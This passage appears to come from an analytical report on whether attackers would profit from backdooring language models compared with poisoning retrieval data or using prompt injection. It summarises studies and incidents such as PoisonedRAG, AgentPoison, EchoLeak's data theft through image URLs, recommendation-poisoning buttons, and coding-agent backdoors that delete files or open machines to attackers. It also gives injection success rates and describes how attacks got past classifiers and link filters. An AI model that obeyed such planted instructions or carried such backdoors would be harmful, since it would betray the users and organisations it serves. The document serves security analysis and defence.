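### When a user loses and nobody gains

In ordinary chat, the victim is usually the user, and a backdoor can harm users without earning the attacker anything. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that makes answers longer than the user asked for (*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*). Longer answers cost more because many providers charge by the token, and some charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

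The attacker poisons 2% of the training examples that ask for a short summary. In tests on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, the trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, the trigger phrases changed the length by less than 7%. The long summaries were still accurate, so a user might not suspect anything.

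Honest users can also set off one version of the backdoor by accident, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger. That trigger is an ordinary way of asking for a short answer, and other words with the same meaning also set off the backdoor. Some of those words lengthened the clean models' summaries too, but by much less.

The attacker doesn't receive the money, though. Suppose a short summary is 100 tokens, the backdoor makes it 700, and output costs $10 per million tokens. Each triggered summary then costs the user an extra 0.6 cents, and a million of them cost an extra $6,000, all of which goes to whoever sells the tokens. For someone who only poisoned the data, v is zero. Li and colleagues describe the harm as damage to the model's economic viability. That might please a competitor, but the competitor would share the benefit with every other company the unhappy users might switch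 to.

A company that hosts the model and charges by the token could profit directly from longer answers. Customers might not notice for a while, because prices per token are easier to compare than answer lengths. But the company would need about a million triggered summaries to bring in that $6,000, and it would have to pay for the computing to generate the extra text.

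## Assistants that retrieve and read documents

An assistant that uses retrieval may have millions of documents available but read only a few for each question, so an attacker who plants a document can't be sure the model will ever see it. In automated screening, by contrast, the model reads whatever the attacker submits.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages of, for example, 100 words each. An embedding model, which is separate from the model that writes the answers, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into numbers too and picks the passages (often five) whose numbers are most similar. The answering model then uses those passages to write its answer.

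Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant for a supplier's bank details before paying an invoice. An attacker could plant a document that lists the attacker's own account as the supplier's. This might mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. The document could instead contain a prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to send out confidential files. If the model has a backdoor, the document could list the correct account and contain the trigger, perhaps a meaningless phrase. The model would then give the attacker's account number anyway.

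Whichever of these the attacker tries, the software has to select the planted passage and the model then has to act on it:

P(success) = P(selected) × P(acts | selected)

For a backdoor and a single question, these two probabilities are t and s in the profit formula. A backdoor also requires the company to be using the backdoored model, while false information and prompt injection do not. The trigger has to be in the selected passage, because the model won't see the rest of the document. A meaningless trigger phrase doesn't make a passage relevant to anyone's question, so the attacker has to make the surrounding text relevant.

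A planted document can do some harm just by being retrieved. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that it can push a genuine document out of the model's input before the model has obeyed any instruction.

### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false information in three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. For each collection, they took 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five passages supporting that answer. Their attacker could add passages but couldn't read the collection or query the assistant. Google's PaLM 2, answering each question once, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

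To succeed, the attack needed passages that the software was likely to select and that were likely to make the model give the wrong answer. In the smallest collection, the software always selected passages optimised only to match the question, but the model then gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The software never selected passages optimised only to force the wrong answer, which still appeared 2% of the time, presumably by chance.

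The success rates were so high partly because the assistant read five passages per question and the attacker had planted five. In the smallest collection, 96% of what the model read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the poisoned passages outnumber the ones with the correct answer. Zou's results partly support this, since the success rate fell when the assistant read more than five passages. The rate was also lower, at 52% to 72%, for an agent that wrote its own searches. Rewording the questions lowered it less, to between 79% and 93%, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what a user will type.

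In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked the stores of past tasks and reference passages that agents consult. They added 20 poisoned entries to a driving agent's 23,000 memories, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 to a health-records agent's 700 memories. When a request contained the trigger, everything the agent retrieved came from the attacker in 81% of tests on average. In 59% of those cases, the agent then chose the attacker's action, such as a sudden stop. The paper also reports that 63% of all triggered tests ended in the intended harmful outcome.

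The 63% probably overstates the poison's effect. Multiplying the other two rates for each combination of agent, model and retriever, then averaging, gives about 49%. Some of the difference may come from tests in which only part of the retrieved material was poisoned, but the agents' ordinary mistakes probably contribute too. In one combination, a rival attack controlled everything the agent retrieved in only 1.2% of tests but still scored 45.1% on the final outcome. Without any attack, that agent answered only 51% of questions correctly.

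The attack that Chen and colleagues call a backdoor doesn't alter any model. The trigger has to be in the user's request, so an attacker who isn't the user has to plant entries for the assistant to retrieve and then get a user to type the trigger.

### Larger stores and live search results

Later experiments have used less poisoned text. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document per question among 8.8 million passages. The retrieval software ranked the planted document in its top ten for 81% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 55%. In a sampled test based on 21 million passages, the document reached the top ten 74% of the time.

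*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the model sees the malicious text, or that the user's request contains a special trigger. The researchers used 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and in each they planted one prompt injection for each of 100 ordinary questions. The retrieval software never selected a plain injection, because genuine documents always matched the question better. When the researchers optimised the text for retrieval, the software selected it nearly every time in most collections. Collection size made no noticeable difference. The attack failed most often where many genuine documents were highly relevant to the question.

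In one test, a user asked a group of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize emails on a common subject. One planted email led the agents to send out the user's private login keys in more than 80% of trials.

The optimisation cost as little as 21 cents per question. At that price, an attacker could prepare for 1,000 likely questions for $210, but might have to plant 1,000 documents. The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the assistant uses. In one test with a wrong guess, the selection rate was only 10%.

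Web search gives attackers an easier way to get text to an assistant, since anyone can comment on a Reddit thread. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and local restaurants. The agents received real Google results, but the researchers' software inserted about 13 words promoting an invented product into the result for one page, without changing anything on the web.

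One agent, Co-STORM, received the altered result in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the product in 50.6% of those:

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or about 31% of reports

The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. For questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, few publicly editable pages came up repeatedly, so the poison almost never reached the agents. In runs where the poison did reach them, the agents mentioned an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time and an invented roadside assistance service at least 67% of the time.

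All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without putting poisoned text on the real web, so they instead counted the sources that two commercial agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

These experiments used clean models. With a backdoored model, a page containing the trigger would also have to be selected, a step that Hu and colleagues skipped when they tested a rare string. If a page with that string came up as often as the altered page did for Co-STORM, the best single-try rate in their test would fall from 1.8% to about 1.1%. This estimate also assumes that the agent reads the part of the page containing the string. By default, the three agents saw only a search snippet of about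 25 words for Reddit pages, so a trigger further down the page would not have reached the model.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a corporate assistant, by sending an employee one email. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. Although only people in the organisation can query it, anyone can add to the material it reads by emailing an employee.

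*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is an account of the attack from the team that found it. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot, worded like a request to the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email, it put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

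*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that got past a classifier for detecting prompt injections, a filter that removes outside links, and a restriction on where images can come from. The attack could have exposed anything in the model's input, including earlier chats and any files that Copilot had fetched.

Ravia writes that the attack doesn't rely on specific behaviour by the victim, but the employee does have to ask a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email. The researchers designed the email to match questions on many workplace subjects. They report that Copilot retrieved it for various topics but don't report how often, so the first of the two probabilities is unknown.

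Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. In a commentary also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls the attack an extended version of one researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

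EchoLeak needed no backdoor, since Copilot's unmodified model followed the instructions in the email. The same email could have carried a trigger, and a meaningless phrase might have been harder for the classifier to recognise than an instruction. But the attacker would first have had to get a backdoor into the OpenAI model that Copilot used. The attacker would also have needed a way to get the stolen data out, and Microsoft has closed the one that EchoLeak used.

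### Steering what people buy

Far more companies want assistants to recommend their products than want to steal a stranger's files. Microsoft (2026) calls one way of trying to get such recommendations "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, it examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies.

The companies mostly used website buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a prompt filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep a memory, a set of notes that carries over between conversations, so a single click could affect recommendations weeks later.

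All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. They could add the buttons with free software that its makers advertised as a way to get more attention from AI. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour. Microsoft gives no figures on whether any of the companies sold more as a result.

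An attacker may not need a user to click anything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites research in which malicious web pages got agents to store instructions in their memory while searching. Hidden instructions are still rare on the web as a whole. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and found such instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Some were meant to manipulate reputations, but others were meant to protect a site's content or detect AI crawlers.

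People also target the forums that assistants read. After press coverage of an early draft by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, a medical supplements forum recognised that it was under attack and changed its moderation. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in similar forums. Altering one search result made Co-STORM recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Whether small gains would repay a backdoor

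A backdoor is well suited to steering purchases in some respects. The shopper's question can supply the trigger, because someone who wants antivirus software will normally mention it. The payload is only a sentence, so the model doesn't need any tools. The attacker gets paid through ordinary sales and has no stolen money to launder.

Each success, however, is worth very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 people who see an extra recommendation buys the product, and that each sale brings a profit of $30. An extra recommendation is then worth 30 cents. If 2,000 people use a backdoored model and each asks about this kind of product twice a year, a backdoor that always works earns $1,200 a year. The attacker would need more than four years to recover the $5,000 fixed cost from the earlier example, and by then most of those people would have moved to a newer model.

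A comment on a popular web page is much cheaper. If it costs $20 to write and post, and assistants repeat it as often as Co-STORM did, it earns about 9 cents per question and breaks even after about 220 questions. Those questions can come from users of any assistant that reads the page. If moderators delete the comment every month, replacing it costs $240 a year.

A backdoor in a major developer's model could earn far more. If users ask the model a million relevant questions, a backdoor that always works brings in $300,000. Web comments could bring in about $92,000 of that at Co-STORM's rate, so the backdoor adds $208,000. Even if the fixed cost were still $5,000, the attacker would need more than a 2.4% chance of getting the backdoor into that model to make a profit. An outsider with a one in 1,000 chance would expect to bring in an extra $208, before subtracting the $5,000.

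The payload might also be much weaker than assumed here. The brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted in a model shrank to 2.3 percentage points after clean post-training. If that meant 2.3 extra recommendations per 100 questions, a million questions would be worth $6,900.

A backdoor would work better than a comment on an assistant that mostly ignores user-written pages, as OpenAI's research agent apparently did, and it would be harder to remove. But anyone who noticed the bias would see whose product it favoured, which is a serious risk for an established company. A backdoor would also be much harder to explain than the buttons Microsoft found, which the companies could pass off as aggressive marketing.

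The owner of a fake shop has less reputation to protect and can make more from each customer by taking the payment and sending nothing. But chatbots already send shoppers to such sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shops in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper away. The article doesn't say whether the shops had done anything to influence the chatbots, but their owners got these recommendations without paying for a backdoor.

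## Coding assistants and coding agents

An attacker could earn far more from a planted line of code than from a planted product recommendation, which earns a few cents each time somebody reads it, because the code may end up in software that protects other people's money. Researchers were already poisoning coding models before most people had used a chatbot.

### Insecure suggestions

Early coding models did code completion, suggesting the next few words or lines as a programmer typed. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) added a few specially written files to such models' training code. The models then tended to suggest weak encryption settings in situations the researchers had chosen. The researchers could also target one developer or project, making the model much more likely to give the bad suggestion there than elsewhere. The victim's own code acted as the trigger,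 so the attacker did not have to insert one.

Companies that train these models can scan their data for insecure code and remove it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2024) got past such scans with poisoned files that never contained the complete payload, and models trained on those files still learned to suggest the whole payload.

Both papers measured how often a model made the bad suggestion. For the attacker to benefit, the programmer also has to accept the suggestion, the code has to pass review, and the company has to ship it. The attacker then has to find out where the code is running, and the flaw has to be exploitable there.

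Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned model makes 10,000 insecure suggestions. Programmers accept 30% of them, half of those pass review, and half of what passes goes into software that outsiders can reach. The attacker finds 2% of the resulting flaws, and a fifth of those are exploitable:

10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 3

An attacker who broke into three networks and sold access at the average price given earlier, $439, would make about $1,300. Carlini and colleagues spent $90 per serious flaw when they had a model search obscure browser extensions. At that rate, finding three flaws that programmers made by accident would cost about $270.

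Finding the flaw is especially hard because most companies keep their code private. An attacker who aims at one project knows where to look but has only one possible victim. Other criminals may also exploit the flaw first, since anyone who scans for weak encryption settings can find it.

### When the model runs the commands

An agent removes most of those steps. If a backdoored agent issues a harmful command, the harness can run it within seconds on a machine where the developer is already logged in. Nobody has to review or ship anything, and the attacker doesn't have to search for the victim if the payload contacts the attacker's server.

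Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as library documentation, bug reports and other people's code. Underhill's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in Microsoft's service for managing software projects could lead a coding agent to open sensitive data using the developer's permissions. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. In it, opening a clean-looking repository (a project's files and their history) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could expose the developer's passwords and give an attacker control of the machine.

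Neither attack needed a backdoor, but a trigger could reach the agent in the same way.

The other difference is that people often leave an agent to work alone. Some developers approve each command before it runs and might notice a strange one. *Kerkoporta* (Syros et al.) excludes this setup, so its success rates are for unsupervised agents.

### Three kinds of harm

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues put backdoors into the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which they chose because people can run them on ordinary computers. Each backdoored model did one of three kinds of harm: it deleted the project's files, arranged for the attacker to receive every command the developer typed from then on, or let the attacker connect to the machine.

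To test whether the backdoors would work on other people's projects, the researchers took five public repositories that had not been used in training. They gave the agent a harmless task in each, such as summarising the project or describing how its tests were organised. The trigger was in a file's name or contents. The agent did each task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it.

The table gives the average attack success rates for a single try, with Claude Code as the harness. The poison rate is the number of poisoned training examples as a percentage of the clean ones, so 50% means one poisoned example for every two clean ones.

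| Harm | What a thief gets | 4B model, 25% poison | 9B model, 25% poison | 4B model, 50% poison | 9B model, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project's files | Nothing to sell | 63.4% | 49.2% | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| Reports the developer's commands | Any passwords that the developer types in them | 32.7% | 58.4% | 94.8% | 84.1% |
| Opens the machine to the attacker | Access to use or sell | 44.3% | 57.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% |

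At poison rates of 10% or less, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar repositories, though the researchers tested these rates only with the harm that reports commands. On new tasks of the same kind as the training examples, the attack worked at least 85.9% of the time for every model in the table. An attacker who tested only on such tasks could therefore publish a model whose backdoor works much less often when victims use it.

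The last row probably overstates what a thief would gain. A test counted as a success if the machine was ready to accept the attacker's connection, but many laptops are behind a router or firewall that blocks incoming connections.

Success rates also varied widely between projects, which the averages don't show. At the 25% poison rate, the smaller model carried out each of the three harms in at least 90% of runs in one repository and never in another. The attacker has no way of knowing which of these a victim's project will resemble.

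Syros and colleagues count only the runs in which the agent read the trigger. The smaller model that reported commands 94.8% of the time read the trigger in 90 of the 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85. In one repository, the agent read the trigger in only 11 of 20 runs, presumably because it could finish the task without looking where the trigger was. So t is less than 1 even when the trigger is in the victim's project.

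Eleven of the 12 combinations in the table had no false triggers. In the other, the larger model, at the 50% poison rate, opened the machine to the attacker in a quarter of the untriggered runs in one repository. A developer who repeated that task a few times would probably set off the payload and might discover the backdoor before the attacker gained anything.

### Different harnesses

The poisoned examples imitated Claude Code, and the attack worked less often in harnesses that differed from it.

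| Harness | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi, an open-source harness | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI, from OpenAI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

These are single-try rates for models trained at the 50% poison rate. Syros and colleagues think the rate drops in Codex CLI because that harness expects commands in a different form. Under Codex CLI, the smaller model still succeeded in 90% of runs in one repository but never succeeded in another.

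The larger model would suit most attackers better, although the smaller one has the best rate in the table. If victims were split evenly among the three harnesses, the larger model would succeed 77% of the time and the smaller one 69%.

The researchers also built models whose backdoor worked only in Claude Code. The smaller model's backdoor succeeded 62.8% of the time there and the larger model's 95.0%, and neither succeeded in Pi. Restricting the backdoor gives a thief fewer victims, but it could still be worthwhile if it delays discovery, for example because the people who test new models use a different harness. The restriction wasn't perfect, since the larger model produced the payload in 2% of untriggered runs in Pi.

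All the Claude Code tests used a reduced version with only a few of its roughly 40 tools. The full version gives the model more to read and more tools to choose from, so its success rates might differ.

### Whether people would choose the model

Training the backdoor into both models made them worse at ordinary work. The researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to repair the damage. The table shows the models' scores on a test of work in a terminal and a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects.

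| Model and test | Original | With the backdoor | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, terminal work | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B, bug fixing | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9B, terminal work | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B, bug fixing | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The repair barely changed the backdoor's attack success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

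Syros and colleagues say the repair recovered most or all of the lost ability, but for the larger model this is true only if runs that timed out are excluded. Without those runs, the repaired model scored 57.8% on terminal work, compared with 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on bug fixing, compared with 59.2%. Excluding timeouts makes a model that runs out of time on the hardest tasks look better, but a developer using it would still encounter them, so someone who tried both 9B models would probably keep the original.

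The smaller model is more tempting because it gained 4.6 percentage points on terminal work. However, the researchers compared it with the original model, not with a clean model given the same extra training. If that training helps a clean model just as much, an honest publisher could offer the same improvement, and the attacker would have no advantage in attracting users.

### A backdoor that shows in the model's reasoning

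Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attack on unfamiliar repositories worked only when that reasoning mentioned the trigger. The researchers also trained versions that had not learned to mention it. In these versions, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories was 1.0% rather than 94.8% for the smaller model, and zero rather than 84.1% for the larger one. The larger model's attack still succeeded in 60.9% of runs on familiar tasks, so it had learned a backdoor, but one that would be of little use against unfamiliar targets.

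This makes the attack easier to catch, because anyone who reads the reasoning can see the agent mention the trigger just before the harmful command. A developer who leaves an agent working overnight won't read it, but a monitoring program could. Even so, reading the reasoning may not catch every backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model did what the attacker wanted while its reasoning looked harmless.

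### What the attacker still has to arrange

At a poison rate of 50%, the researchers used about 1,200 poisoned examples alongside 2,400 clean ones. Someone who publishes their own model can do that, but a dishonest data supplier would have to provide a large part of the developer's training data. Smaller proportions have worked in other settings. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned demonstrations among about 4,000 for their shop agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their agent's pretraining text, but that agent only had to answer a single request with a fixed command.

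Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which is better evidence for the danger from poisoned models than from poisoned datasets.

An attacker who publishes a model may not need to train it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units in a model's calculations, could give a capable agent model a backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). It could make the model cheaper to produce, but the attacker would still have to persuade people to use an altered copy. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents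 can identify such edits.

The remaining problem is the trigger. In the earlier invented example, 2,000 copies of a model were in use, each success was worth $200 and the fixed cost was $5,000. Only a fifth of those copies could act. For a coding agent, the share might be 80%, because people install such a model to run commands. If the payload also works 90% of the time, the attacker breaks even at

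t = 5,000 / (2,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 200) ≈ 0.017

That is about one copy in 58, compared with one in eight before. Coding agents are so much better targets than the average copy of a model, but the attacker still needs a trigger that reaches about one user in 58. AISLE avoided planting a trigger by training models to recognise the Linux kernel from its file paths and coding style, but this works only on people who edit the kernel.

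An attacker who uses a planted trigger has to put it in a repository that enough of these users open. Few people are likely to open a repository the attacker has just created, and the maintainers of a popular project would have to accept the attacker's contribution. They might overlook a meaningless phrase more easily than malicious code. But if only one in 1,000 of the project's users runs the backdoored model, the trigger won't affect the other 999. Someone who gets malicious files into the project could attack many more users. The security company StepSecurity reported that in June 2026 an attacker used a contributor's account to add files to a Microsoft repository, and that the files ran code as soon as a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool.

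### Agents in build pipelines

Many software projects have a build pipeline, which automatically tests and packages the code whenever somebody proposes a change. On GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code, the pipeline runs on a temporary machine that may hold logins for cloud services and the keys needed to publish new versions of the software.

Some projects now run an agent in the pipeline, for example to sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests) or review pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Anyone with an account can usually submit either one to a public project, so an attacker can get the agent to read something by writing it in an issue, without having to guess which repository a victim will open.

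Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude in a pipeline. Anthropic knew that strangers' text would reach the agent, and had isolated the tool that runs commands from the project's secrets, but not the tool that reads files. In a lab, Microsoft's researchers gave the agent a malicious request of the kind anyone could put in an issue. The agent used the file-reading tool to find the project's API key for Claude, and revealed it.

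Two other protections failed. The wording of the request got the model to reveal a key that it would probably have refused to print otherwise, and GitHub's scanner, which hides leaked keys, didn't recognise the key in the form the model wrote it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

Microsoft had started looking because people were already trying prompt injections on public projects that use agents from several companies. One person hid instructions in a part of an issue that readers don't see on the page. Another worked on a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could search the files and propose changes. A request that looked like a feature suggestion got the agent to propose code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions, though a person or an automated process still had to accept the change. Microsoft believes the person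 was using the copy to test which attacks work.

None of these attempts involved a backdoor, but they show how easily a trigger could get into a pipeline. With the numbers used above, a copy of the model on a laptop where the trigger has a 1% chance of arriving is worth

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.9 × $200 = $1.44

In a pipeline that reads every issue, the chance is close to 100% and the copy is worth $144. The attacker then needs 35 pipelines to recover the $5,000, compared with about 3,500 laptops.

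The attacker can also try again by opening another issue. If each try succeeded independently at the 37.3% rate that the smaller *Kerkoporta* model had in Codex CLI, three issues would give about a 75% chance of at least one success. But the tries aren't independent, because that model's success rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the repository. Each new issue also gives the maintainers another chance to notice the attack.

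A successful attack might be worth more in a pipeline than on a laptop, because an attacker with a stolen publishing key could send a malicious update to everyone who uses the software. Attackers can also judge many of these targets in advance, which Herley's criminals usually can't do. Microsoft points out that a public repository's workflow configuration is also public, so an attacker can see what the agent is allowed to do before writing anything to it.

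Microsoft recommends that an agent in a pipeline never have all three of these: text from untrusted people, access to secrets, and a way to change things or send information out. An agent that only labels issues and cannot access secrets gives a thief very little, even if its model has a backdoor.

The hard part for the attacker is getting a backdoored model into the pipeline. The Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude, which an outsider has little chance of backdooring. A project that switches to a free model from an unknown publisher to save money is much more exposed. If the project's public configuration also names the model, the publisher can find out where it is running.

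## Whether prompt injection would do the same job more cheaply

The attacks on build pipelines, like the one on Microsoft's Copilot, worked on models that nobody had tampered with. They suggest a simple argument against bothering with a backdoor:

1. Anyone who can place a trigger in a model's input can place an instruction there instead.
2. Models obey such instructions often enough for the attack to pay.
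3. An instruction costs less than a backdoor and doesn't require an altered model.

If all three premises are true, a rational attacker uses prompt injection and leaves the weights alone.

Suppose an attacker can plant one piece of text on a page that many agents read. An instruction works on a fraction i of those agents, whatever models they run. A trigger works only on agents that run the backdoored model. If these make up a fraction b of the readers and the payload succeeds a fraction s of the time, the trigger produces more successes only when

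b > i / s

If the backdoor works 90% of the time (s = 0.9) and an injected instruction works 1% of the time, the backdoor succeeds more often only if more than one in 90 of the page's readers is running the backdoored model. Few models from unknown publishers will ever have that share of a popular page's readers, and the attacker also has to recover the cost of making the model.

### Triggers that nobody has to place

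The first premise, that an attacker who can deliver a trigger could deliver an instruction instead, holds for planted triggers. In *Kerkoporta*, the researchers put the trigger in a project file, where they could have put an instruction. The premise also holds when the attacker types the trigger into a chatbot or submits it in a CV.

Prompt injection can't replace a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally. A victim's folders, voice or calendar can supply a trigger, but they won't supply an instruction to send passwords to a stranger. For example, Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent with a date trigger, which needed no planted document. This matters most for an agent that reads only a company's internal files. An attacker who can't add anything to those files can't inject an instruction, but a backdoor could still work if someone at the company has installed the backdoored model.

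Defences may block an injected instruction even when an attacker can place text in the model's input. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft isolates untrusted text from the rest of a model's input and uses a tool called Prompt Shields. A short, harmless-looking trigger phrase gives a filter much less to recognise than an instruction does. It also fits into smaller spaces, such as a file name, because it doesn't have to describe the payload.

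This advantage is easy to exaggerate. An attacker can reword an instruction until a filter lets it through, and the EchoLeak email, worded as a request to the employee, got past Copilot's classifier. The rare trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was a string of unusual characters, which a filter for strange text might flag.

### How often agents obey

Prompt injection has become much harder in a short time. SecurityWeek reported that Google DeepMind tested an automated attack that improves its wording by trial and error. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now well out of date.

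Some of the most useful figures for more recent models come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests and runs them on new models. The table gives results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The set of attacks has changed over time, so small differences between developers mean little.

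| Model | Tries allowed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

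Repeated tries help the attacker, but less than they would if each try had the same independent chance of success. At 4.7% per try, 100 independent tries against Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The actual figure is 63%, which suggests that some situations are easy to exploit and others almost impossible. An attacker may not need to make these tries on the victim. Anyone who can use the same product can test attacks on it first and plant only the text that works, though the developer may notice the tests.

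The success of prompt injection depends as much on the agent's job as on the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

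Safeguards outside the model can make a bigger difference than that. For a browser agent running Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, though a true success rate of 2% would produce that result about 7% of the time.

OpenAI's tests give lower attack success rates than Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's internal test, 0.21% of hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan's 8.5% success rate over 15 tries implies an average of at least 0.57% per try, nearly three times as high. One likely reason is that OpenAI's test uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks from this kind of agent.

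Many people use cheaper models, which tend to be easier to fool. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, scored 95.80% on resisting hidden instructions. Its 4.20% failure rate is 20 times Astra's.

Whether injection works "often enough" at such rates depends on how many people the attacker can reach. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 and tried to extract a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. If each had had a 0.05% chance of success, all of them would have failed only about 5% of the time, so the true rate was probably lower. But the result is easily consistent with a rate of 0.01%, at which a spammer who emailed a million similar assistants would succeed about 100 times and make $20,000 if each success earned $200. Willison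 still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

The second premise is therefore sound for an attacker who can target a million people, but weak for one who has a single target with a well-protected agent and can't test the attack beforehand.

Prompt injection is even weaker for an attacker who types the instruction as a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in other content but only about 0.05% of those made directly in chat. A backdoor with a trigger the attacker types would add more in direct chat, if the attacker could get it into the model.

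### The people easiest to backdoor are also the easiest to inject

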